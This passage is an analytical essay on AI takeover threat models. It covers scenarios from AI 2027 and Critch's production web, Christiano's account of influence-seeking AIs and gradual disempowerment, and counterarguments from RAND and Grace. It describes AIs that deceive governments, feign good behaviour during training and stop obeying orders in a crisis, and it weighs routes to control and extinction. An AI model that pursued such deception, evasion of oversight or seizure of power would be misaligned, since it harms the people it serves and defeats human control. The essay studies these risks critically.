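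The AI Futures scenario avoids Ruthenis's objection by giving the White House an honest AI about as capable as the other two. Governments without such an AI fare much as he predicts, because they sign a treaty whose enforcer the AIs have secretly designed to serve a different agreement. The scenario also has an answer to Finnveden. The White House gives away three quarters of the universe, but in secret, under threat, and with an enforcer that makes the deal hard to back out of. An open offer that voters could later withdraw would be much less convincing to an AI.

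### Advisers that work for the official

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that nobody should have to face a superintelligent persuader without an AI of their own. An AI that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person could check what the persuader says, even if it was slightly less intelligent than the persuader. His example is a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for false rumours and dangerous links. He accepts that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very hard, but thinks it would be enough to start with the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the important decisions.

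The experiments give some support to this idea. If AIs persuade mainly by producing more claims than a person can check, an assistant that checks them all should help a lot. Officials could also ask for short messages and take their time considering them. But a superintelligence might have better ways to persuade people than making many claims.

Kokotajlo objected that in the ending of *AI 2027* where people lose, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He expected that no one could build Buterin's advisers before 2028, and that by then OpenBrain's AIs might already be undermining anyone who tried. Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, thought it mattered more whether people could tell a loyal AI from a disloyal one. Demski added that even hundreds of companies might produce similar AIs, because they would use similar methods and data.

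The AI Futures scenario supports Buterin's argument more, since Elara-3 is loyal and gives the president good advice. But it is loyal to the United States. Brazil or India can choose between an American AI that Washington could take away and an escaped AI that claims to have no country. An adviser would protect their officials only if it were loyal to them, so they would need to be able to train one themselves or inspect one thoroughly. Buterin supports publicly owned and openly available AI partly for this reason, but Agent-4 is openly available too.

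### Soldiers and electricians instead of robots

An AI with no robots can get almost everything it lacks from a friendly government, which has an army, laboratories, people who keep the electricity on, and data centres that foreigners can't easily shut down. The two AIs that win a world war in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario depend on allies in the same way, and Karnofsky's AIs might use human allies to rent their headquarters.

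Without any such help, Agent-4 would have been running on a few cryptocurrency-mining sites, and Deep-2 would have been one company's research tool with no say over China's weapons. The two AIs could still have worked with terrorists to make a disease, and perhaps demanded something in return for not releasing it. But their chance of taking over would have been well below 10%, and Elara-3 would have had little reason to offer them three quarters of the universe. The AIs therefore need human allies to succeed in this story, though those allies aren't enough for a takeover.

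Alliances with governments also leave the AI dependent on people who may change their minds. Shulman's AI deals with this by asking its allies for places to build robots and server farms. A government that has only supplied an AI with chips and listened to it can still switch it off. Once the AI also runs the army and the power stations, the government's orders may no longer have any effect.

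## Losing control through the economy: Christiano, Critch and gradual disempowerment

People might put AI in charge of armies and power stations because it does the work better and more cheaply, without any prompting from an escaped model. Three linked accounts describe humanity losing control this way. None depends on a secret plan by a single AI, and in the most recent one every AI might do exactly what its owner asks.

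### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, tells the story in two parts. He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was right. Machine learning is extremely good at trial and error, so it helps people pursue easily measured goals more than it helps with the others.

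In Part I, society gets better at hitting targets that only stand in for what people want. Police forces set out to reduce complaints and end up suppressing them. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. People notice some of these failures and adjust the targets, which works at first. Eventually the adjustments become too complicated for people to judge, so they leave that to AI as well, and the AI works towards another measurable target. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

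Part II adds AIs that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence has a good reason to score well, so training could keep it without anyone intending to. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. He finds it reassuring that training might settle on roughly the right behaviour before an AI is sophisticated enough to gain by pretending. But if influence-seeking AIs did get through, they would provide useful services and look harmless, because systems that seemed nice would be given more responsibility.

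The incentives of influence-seeking AI systems change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. He expects it to come during a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems stop behaving as intended, the disruption pushes others into situations unlike their training, and frightened people make things worse. The influence-seekers now have more reason to secure control after the crisis than to please their owners. They don't need to agree on a plan, because the same crisis gives all of them a reason to stop obeying. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

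Small failures would give people some warning. But Christiano points out that if people handled each small failure well, they might never see a medium-sized one that showed how bad a large one could be.

### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story that starts with software that helps managers run their companies. The software proves able to do almost all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in fields such as construction and materials, make deals with each other faster than human-run firms can. Together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

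The web sells people excellent goods at very low prices, and within a few years most of its firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous payoffs. The firms stop using banks because banks are too slow, and without ordinary payment records regulators can't work out what the firms are doing. The courts can do little, because competition law is based on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, their factories are too well defended, and supply too many of people's basic needs, to shut down. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

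Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and a third time with banks that automate themselves to keep up, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off catches up, so the group arrives no matter who is in front. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. In these stories, the process is competition to produce more. Fixing or closing one company wouldn't stop it, because another would take its place.

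A faster version, the flash economy, takes little more than a year. A fictional company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to build programs that arrange deals between businesses for a cut of the profits. After 150 days the programs have arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that release true information at useful moments. One hires 100,000 carpenters to build free houses, and many homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars or yachts. At the start of the second year, a program negotiates the end of nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them to agree. Three programs then start covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until its resources run out.

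If none of them ran out, the number of factories would grow sixfold every day. Suppose each covered one square kilometre. Starting from a single factory, they would cover the world's 149 million square kilometres of land in

ln(149,000,000) ÷ ln 6 ≈ 10.5 days

In Critch's story this stage takes months, so shortages must slow his factories a great deal. He notes that self-copying nanomachines would be an even faster variant. The flash economy therefore has many of the same physical difficulties as Yudkowsky's story. Its drones accomplish some of what trade accomplishes in the slower versions.

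### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because these systems have always needed people to function. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms have to employ people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology can last only if enough believers survive to pass it on.

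AI could take over all of these roles. It could do the work, generate the profits that governments tax, guard the ministries, and write and spread the songs and arguments. People would then have less power to make demands, and the systems would have less need to look after them.

Each loss also makes the others harder to repair. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their people because they don't need to tax them. Voters might still try to use politics to protect themselves, but rich AI companies can lobby politicians and influence public opinion. If the government regulates what AIs tell people, it gains more power over what its critics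 can say.

The comparison with oil states may not always hold. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has stayed one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was already a stable democracy, and its government still depends on Norwegians to pay taxes and do most of the country's work. Nobody knows how a democracy would behave if it didn't need its citizens' taxes or work.

People could also lose control while getting richer. Suppose that serving people makes up 90% of the economy and grows by 5% a year, while work that AIs do for other AIs makes up the remaining 10% and grows by 50% a year. After n years, people's share would be

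0.9 × 1.05ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 1.05ⁿ + 0.1 × 1.5ⁿ)

After ten years people would be 63% richer, but their share would have fallen to 20%. After twenty years they would be 2.7 times as rich as at the start, with a share of 0.7%. These invented growth rates illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute disempowerment if people can no longer get what they need, for example because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

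### One company, step by step

A company that makes water pumps might spend $100 million a year, including $20 million on office staff. If an AI could do the office work for $2 million, the company's costs would fall to $82 million. A similar rival that kept its staff would have to charge about 22% more to break even. At this stage the owners could easily reverse the change. They would give up $18 million a year in savings and have a few difficult months, but many of the former staff could come back. The staff could also prevent the change by striking, since the factory needs them until the AI is ready.

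The company then replaces its managers with AI, which sets prices, organises the factory and decides which pumps to develop. This saves less money, but decisions that used to take a week now take a minute. The board can still bring back human managers, but it would have to find people able to run a company whose recent decisions nobody fully understands, and they would be slower than the rivals' AIs while they learned. Directors who proposed this out of general unease would have to explain the falling profits to shareholders, and they might lose the company.

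The pump company's AI next stops buying from firms with human sales staff, because automated foundries and motor makers answer in seconds and can redesign a part overnight. Many of the firms it drops close. The owners can then no longer go back on their own, even if they are willing to lose money, because few human-run suppliers are left. A government could order the whole industry to restore human control, but the country would face shortages and higher prices, and would lose exports to countries without such a rule. In the version of Critch's story where banks adapt, governments find that they can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

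At every step, somebody has the legal power to stop the change. At first one board can do it, but by the end several governments have to act together, while the benefits of carrying on are still obvious and the harm is not. Skills may also disappear early, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in training for jobs they think AI will soon take.

### What replaces the plan of attack

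In these stories, AIs can skip most of the tasks that other takeover stories require. An AI doesn't have to escape to stay running, because its owners want it to run. It doesn't have to acquire robots and factories in secret, because companies buy them for it. Companies also work out how machines can manage without human labour, because doing so saves them money. AI 2027's robot economy also grows with official permission, but an AI gets that permission by deceiving the government.

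These accounts assume that people cannot or will not take back what they have handed over, rather than describing how AI would defeat human resistance.

Carl Shulman thought Christiano's post obscured what this premise involves. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he complained that readers would think the scenarios had no robot armies in them. A Vox article had already described Part I as a future in which people become irrelevant. Shulman argued that if a united humanity couldn't take back control, AIs must by then control whatever military force matters.

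Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to Part II. He also accepted that a robot takeover would follow Part I fairly soon, perhaps after about a year, and that the post was misleading in that sense. He focused on the earlier period because people could still have done something then. But he expected people to lose before machines could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than a clean war.

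In these accounts, humanity could therefore lose control without a decisive attack, though AIs would probably still need to control weapons. The AIs might never use them, because people who know they would lose may not try to resist.

### Would people take it back?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual accounts, including Kulveit's, show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In Jedlička's view, these accounts include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than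 the textile workers were.

The weavers who broke machines failed to stop mechanisation, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI after striking for 148 days. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. If an AI already does someone's job, a strike does the employer no harm, so workers have the most power early on, when the danger is hardest to see.

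Jedlička would answer that people respond to what they expect. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of being replaced could start a serious political conflict before AI can do most jobs. That would make a smooth handover less likely, though the people opposing AI might still lose.

Countries have sometimes undone a dependence at great cost. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and 19% in 2024, according to the European Commission. Governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and businesses from high energy prices. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had united them, and they could buy gas from other countries. People trying to leave the production web would have to rely on human workers who might have lost the necessary skills.

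Climate change is a less encouraging precedent, because its harms are gradual and fossil fuels are immediately useful. Governments agreed in 1992 to limit greenhouse gases, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

Different countries may also make different choices. Jedlička thinks the European Union's regulation and welfare systems could soften the shock, and that the Chinese government could use its control over the economy to limit how AI is used. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which held back would become poorer and weaker, leaving the strongest economies in places where people had the least say. Shulman could imagine a lasting mixture, with AIs controlling the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army still answered to people. In that case humanity as a whole would not have lost, at least if Japan could defend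 itself.

The premise is believable for the later stages but much less so for the early ones. It requires people to spend several years passing up fairly easy opportunities to act. They might, since taking each one would mean giving up something useful to avoid a danger that experts still disagreed about.

### Owners, voters and loyal AIs

Shareholders still own the pump company, however much of it they automate. If its AI serves them faithfully, the company can trade as fast as any rival and still spend its profits as they wish. Competition alone gives such owners no reason to let machines use up their drinking water. Critch's slow story therefore depends on misalignment as well as competition. No single firm in it plans a takeover, but the firms' aims came out of training and nobody fully understands them.

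Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people for long. They borrow the researcher Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were very rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those landowners stayed wealthy, though, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. Property rights also need courts and police to enforce them. If AIs run both, owners keep their property only as long as the AIs respect the law. And most people own too little for ownership to help them much. In the US, the poorer half of households own only about 1% of the shares that households hold.

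Those people would have to rely on their votes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, elections continue, but politicians ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Voters can't tell whether anyone is carrying out their wishes. Critch and Tsimerman describe a more direct loss, in which robots gain legal rights, run for office and eventually outnumber human voters. This looks easier to prevent, since people would have to agree to give votes to machines that a factory can produce by the million.

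Loyal AIs might also warn their owners in time. Shulman argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as websites that manipulate people into clicking. He therefore expected people either to fix the problem or to lose nearly all control. Christiano had said earlier in the same discussion that people would probably solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to fail narrowly, with AIs that would avoid obvious harms such as killing people but would still aim at results that look good to people instead of results that are good. Such an AI wouldn't give a warning, because nothing would be wrong by its own standard.

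Kulveit and colleagues reply that even an honest AI's warning would help only if it led to an agreement binding nearly everyone. The pump company's AI might tell the owners that people will lose control within fifteen years if every company keeps automating. But if the owners stopped alone, they would lose their business and the other companies would carry on.

But honest AIs would make such an agreement easier to reach. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. With that help, people would be in a far better position than in the stories where the most capable AIs work against them. This reply shows that obedient AI may not be enough, but not that people who had it would probably fail.

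### Work that keeps its value

Some customers will still prefer a human nurse, priest or footballer. Economists also point out that people can gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything, by specialising in whatever they are least bad at. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which wages rise at first, while people are still needed for tasks AI can't do, and then collapse before AI can do everything.

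The economists' argument shows that human work would be worth something, but not that it would pay for food and housing. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some work, but for most of them it no longer covered the cost of feed. People, unlike horses, can own property and vote, so how they fared would depend heavily on whether those rights remained effective.

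Jobs that exist because people prefer human service also depend on customers having money. A nurse and a footballer can pay each other, but that brings in no money to buy goods from the machine economy. Somebody has to receive income from outside this exchange, through shares or government payments. Human work could therefore remain an important part of life without giving people much influence over the rest of the economy.

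### Telling lost control from ordinary use

By early 2025, according to Kulveit and colleagues, algorithms were already making some choices about trading, logistics and which products to recommend, and AI systems were drafting contracts. Individual people still made most of the decisions that guide the economy. These examples don't show that people have lost control of AI. A company could presumably replace its logistics software at some cost, much as the pump company could rehire its office staff.

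If people tried to take a job back from AI and failed, or wanted to but didn't dare, that would be evidence of lost control. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions AIs make and how much money they spend unsupervised. It would also help to know how long companies could manage with their AI switched off. Maersk's staff could still do most of their work by hand in 2017, but nobody has measured how long companies across the economy could manage without AI.

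### From losing control to dying out

Critch's stories end in extinction. Part I of *What failure looks like* doesn't, and in Part II Christiano describes a great deal of destruction but doesn't say that everyone dies. Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, and they quote Critch's 2024 estimate. He put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result at 50%, on top of other risks from AI. Most of that, 40 percentage points, was for control passing to AI between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. Critch's estimate is a personal judgement and is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt's.

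Extinction requires a machine economy that can run without people, takes what they need to live and doesn't leave them even a small share. Competition for farmland shows how this could begin. American farmers paid an average of about $160 an acre to rent cropland in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture, and solar developers often pay several times as much. Solar farms still take up little land because people want only so much electricity and planning rules limit where developers can build. An AI economy might use far more electricity and need no food.

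People are much less likely to die from a lack of oxygen than from hunger. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, it would take about 7,500 years to use up a quarter of the oxygen.

The machines would give up little by leaving people their farms. Cropland covers about 11% of the world's land. If a machine economy doubled in size every year and could use only the other 89%, it would run out of room just two months sooner than if it took everything. Greenblatt argues that even a slight wish to spare people might therefore be enough for AIs to do so. Competition weakens his argument, because a company that left a field alone might lose it to one that didn't. But the AIs could agree to protect farmland. In the flash economy, the three programs divide up the whole Earth to avoid fighting, so they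 could presumably set aside a tenth of it if any of them wanted to.

In Critch and Tsimerman's version, some starving people try to take back power by force, and the machines kill them as pests. The last step to extinction therefore involves violence, or at least the ability to use it, even though nobody set out to kill humanity.

All of these accounts end in defeat because people can no longer take control back. If they could, the accounts would describe a long and expensive mistake, with years of shortages while people relearned how to run things. Humanity would then lose only if the AIs fought to keep what they had. The AIs would need weapons and a way to win, as in the other takeover stories, but they would start with control of most of the world's factories.

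## Does it matter if a particular method would fail?

Every account so far has at least one step that might not work, but many people who expect a takeover reply that this hardly matters. A beginner playing a chess master can predict losing without predicting any of the master's moves, and people may likewise be able to predict that a superintelligence would beat them without knowing how. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter also answers readers who think that an AI stuck inside a computer is no threat, or that it would need a long time to develop decisive technology.

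In *AI 2027*, the AIs become more capable than the best humans in most fields in October 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also compare guessing these AIs' strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They described a strategy anyway, because they thought the scenario would lose much of its value if they only claimed that the AI would find a way to win.

### What the chess prediction rests on

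Chess ratings show how safe such a prediction can be. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should average

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. If the beginner has a rating of 800 and the master 2,400, the beginner should score about one point in 10,000 games. Anyone can make this forecast without knowing how the pieces move.

But chess ratings come from past games, played under fixed rules and with equal armies. There is no record of superintelligences fighting civilisations, and the two sides would not start equal. Humanity begins with the territory, the weapons and the power supply, and it owns the machines its opponent runs on. If people could switch those machines off, they would not need to match the AI's skill.

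Some of the differences between chess and a real conflict favour the AI. Both chess players can see the whole board, whereas an AI can hide its intentions and gather strength before anyone knows there is a conflict. Nobody has a complete list of the world's rules, so an AI might find a move that people did not know was possible. It could also wait until it was able to win a direct conflict.

### Playing without a queen

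In chess, the stronger player can give odds by starting without some pieces. The blogger titotal used such games in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to ask when extra material outweighs extra skill. Players usually value a knight at about three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine.

One reader objected that a standard chess program has learned to play only from the normal starting position, so it would handle a missing piece worse than a more general intelligence. Later programs support this objection. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how volunteers trained versions of the program Leela for particular handicaps and found them much stronger than the ordinary version with adjusted settings. One experienced online player beat a standard program on the first try when it started without a rook, but lost ten games in a row to a specialised Leela from positions that should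 have been easy to win.

Grandmasters given an extra knight used to beat chess engines. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists four who played such matches up to January 2022, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move. All four won, by a combined 19 games to 8. McShane's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that in 2025 the engine Leela gave the same handicap to Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, and beat him 14–2 in blitz games, which last only a few minutes. Nakamura also lost a blitz match with an extra rook, by 9½ to 4½, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew a match of even faster games with an extra queen.

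In a 2026 online challenge, the chess engine Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero (2026) estimates that Leela still played at about grandmaster level in games with three minutes a side. Xiong, who won the challenge, was the only player to avoid a losing score.

Governments would have longer than three minutes to think, so slow games are a better comparison. In November 2025, 19 strong players played Leela in Jerusalem with 90 minutes each, and most of them had an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that an extra rook no longer guarantees a master a win against the program.

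Skill can therefore make up for a large disadvantage, and in chess the disadvantage it can overcome has grown within a few years. But material still counts, since Nakamura did better with an extra rook than with an extra knight. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Even a brilliant player cannot win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Chess results cannot show whether humanity's head start is small enough for a superintelligence to overcome.

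Leela had also practised extensively at playing from a disadvantage. An AI could rehearse a takeover in simulation, but it could not practise on real governments without risking discovery. People improve with practice too. Xiong said that earlier games against the queen-odds programs had helped, and another player found by trial and error which openings gave Leela the most trouble. Humanity could learn in the same way only if it survived the AI's early attempts and recognised them as takeover attempts.

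### Many routes and one bottleneck

Someone who doubts each story may still think that, with so many routes to takeover, one will probably work. How much the number of routes raises the overall chance of takeover depends on what the routes have in common. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose there are three routes, each with a 10% chance of success, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that at least one works is

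1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Now suppose that all three need the same condition, which has a 20% chance of holding. If it holds, each route works half the time, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is

0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5%

Adding more routes makes the difference much larger:

| Number of routes | All independent | All needing one shared condition |
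|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 65.1% | just under 20% |
| 50 | 99.5% | just under 20% |

However many routes there are, the chance in the last column can never exceed 20%.

Several conditions could be necessary whichever method an AI used. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems, among other things. An AI may also need enough chips that people can't or won't switch off, and machines or obedient people to do physical work. If it lacked one of these, inventing another weapon might not help.

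The limit applies only if every route needs the condition. A hidden AI needs secrecy, for example, but the economic accounts hardly need it. If a fourth, independent route with a 10% chance did not require the shared condition, the total would rise from 17.5% to about 26%. A shared condition is also reassuring only if it is unlikely, since a condition with a 90% chance of holding would set the limit at 90%.

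The first calculation also assumes that the AI can try all three routes or tell in advance which one will work. If it has to guess and people shut it down after one failure, its chance of success is only 10%. A superintelligence might be much better than people at telling good plans from bad ones, so it could benefit from having many options even if it could try only one.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

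*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer's team at RAND, examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample in those three areas.

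They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. But isolated communities would shut themselves away, and the AI would have to reach them after the people who maintained its infrastructure had died. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

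The third route came closest to disproving their hypothesis. Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, although they could not say what part AI would play in it. Producing that much gas would be hard to hide. The world releases about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest greenhouse gases, so 300 million tonnes would be more than 30,000 years' worth. In 2018 scientists used air measurements to detect that someone was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas. An AI could store its gases until it was ready to release them all, but its factories would have to leak very little to avoid detection.

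Vermeer lists four things an AI would need, such as a way to keep operating without people. These are shared conditions of the kind in the probability example. But methods can also reinforce each other. The researchers noted that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors gathered.

Extinction is much harder to bring about than takeover. One critic of the study gave the example of Rotterdam. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people there, roughly 0.013% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The raid was not the only reason, since the Dutch army was already losing and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht, but the example shows how few deaths it can take to make a country surrender. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report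 (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an AI, which can happen without anyone dying.

The critic also asked, as in the chess argument, why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that RAND had thought of. The study makes it harder to believe that killing everyone would be easy, but it leaves open whether an AI could defeat humanity and then take as long as it liked to kill the survivors.

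### The steps that stories leave out

In 2022, a writer on an online forum accused takeover stories, including Yudkowsky's and Karnofsky's, of ignoring practical obstacles. The writer doubted that science is limited mainly by intelligence or the number of researchers. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress has not clearly accelerated. An AI can master the board game Go in a day by playing against itself because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but scientists can't learn how a disease behaves that way.

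The critique also argued that even a very advanced AI would need years to build Yudkowsky's nanotechnology, because complicated machines take a long time to build. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production. The writer didn't see how an AI would win the kind of loyalty that Napoleon did, either. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal, and if it relied on money, governments could freeze its accounts.

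One commenter replied that greater intelligence can reduce the need for experiments. Someone who knows a video game extremely well can finish it far faster than a good player, and engineers build a familiar machine faster than a new one. A superintelligence could start with a million well-chosen hypotheses and design experiments that ruled out most of them. The commenter accepted that this wouldn't work for every technology but thought that one powerful technology might be enough. They also noted that people have often held power through an official ruler, and that AIs learn about human behaviour by talking to millions of users.

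Historical examples partly support each side. In 1940 an American company finished the first airframe of the P-51 Mustang, a successful wartime fighter, 102 days after signing the contract, so fifteen years is far more than the physical minimum. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, and much of that time went on trials to show that it was safe and effective. An AI making a weapon would not care about safety, but it would still want to know that the weapon worked.

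The figures on scientific papers are also less decisive than they look. If discoveries get harder to make, a hundredfold increase in research over seventy years might only just keep progress steady, but the same increase within one year could still produce a burst of discoveries, at least where experiments are quick. The critique therefore shows that the delays in these stories need explaining, and it gives good reason to doubt the stories that last a week, but it doesn't show that an AI with several years and many laboratories would fail.

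### Does intelligence turn into power?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether greater individual intelligence brings power, as most of the stories assume. She argues that humans dominate other animals mainly because they share what they learn and build on it. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. Even a modern genius mostly uses the same technology as everyone else.

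So an AI somewhat cleverer than any human should not be able to match what a whole society can do. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, worked on it.

Grace also says that money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty help people gain power, and an AI may have none of them. If an AI's work makes money, the profits probably go to its owner. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace doubts that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much, since the gap between the best and worst human chess players is about 2,000 Elo points, which is large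 even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random.

The best reply is that the AIs could be a society too. The AI copies Karnofsky describes could divide up their work, share every discovery and build on one another's results. Grace herself guesses that AIs will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. She also accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters. AIs that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Her argument is therefore strong against stories in which one moderately superhuman AI wins quickly by itself, but much weaker against stories with a huge population of AIs or a vastly superior mind.

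Salaries are also an imperfect test because they measure how much one person gains within a society that other people run, not what would happen if a separate group with its own aims did most of the society's thinking. But such a group would have to keep control of what it produced, and Grace is right that owners, courts and customers might prevent that.

It is also unclear how much better than people an AI could do. No intelligence can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and Grace expects that AI can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the atmosphere is chaotic. If politics and war are similarly unpredictable, elaborate plans would soon go wrong. A commenter on Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, answered that fast control can make up for poor prediction. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can't predict which way it will tip next,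 but can keep it upright by reacting quickly. An AI could correct its plans in the same way if it already had enough sensors, machines or helpers.

Grace compares AIs with large companies, which pursue their own goals, seek power and can do things no individual could. The usual argument for AI takeover seems to apply to companies too, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. An obvious explanation is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, go to the police or resign. Grace replies that, if this is the reason, the argument about AI should include it. The argument would then depend on AIs being able to work without people. That is a more specific claim than that AIs are intelligent, and people can investigate it.

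She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely.

### What could count against the general claim

Showing that diamond nanobots are impossible would refute one example, but not the general claim that an AI far more capable than humanity would find some way to win. That claim could be true even if every published story were wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the same point when they call their own plans lower bounds on what such an AI could do.

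But a claim that isn't weakened when its examples fail needs support from something other than those examples. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with an AI "smarter than humanity collectively". If this means that the AI would win any conflict from any starting position, it beats humanity by definition, and the dispute is about whether anyone could build it. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say roughly how capable the AI is, what resources it starts with and how long it has.

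Evidence could then count against it. If large numbers of capable AIs sped up mathematics and software but left medicine, weapons and manufacturing at their old pace, that would suggest thinking was not the main obstacle in the physical world. Researchers could also try piece odds in war games with hidden information, supply lines and allies. If extra skill stopped helping AI players much, that would support Grace's doubt about how much room there is for improvement.

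Failed examples can also matter when they fail for the same reason. If careful study found that nanotechnology, new diseases and robot factories all required years of visible physical work, anyone making the general claim would have to explain how an AI could get through those years without being stopped, and proposing a fourth weapon with the same requirement would not be enough.

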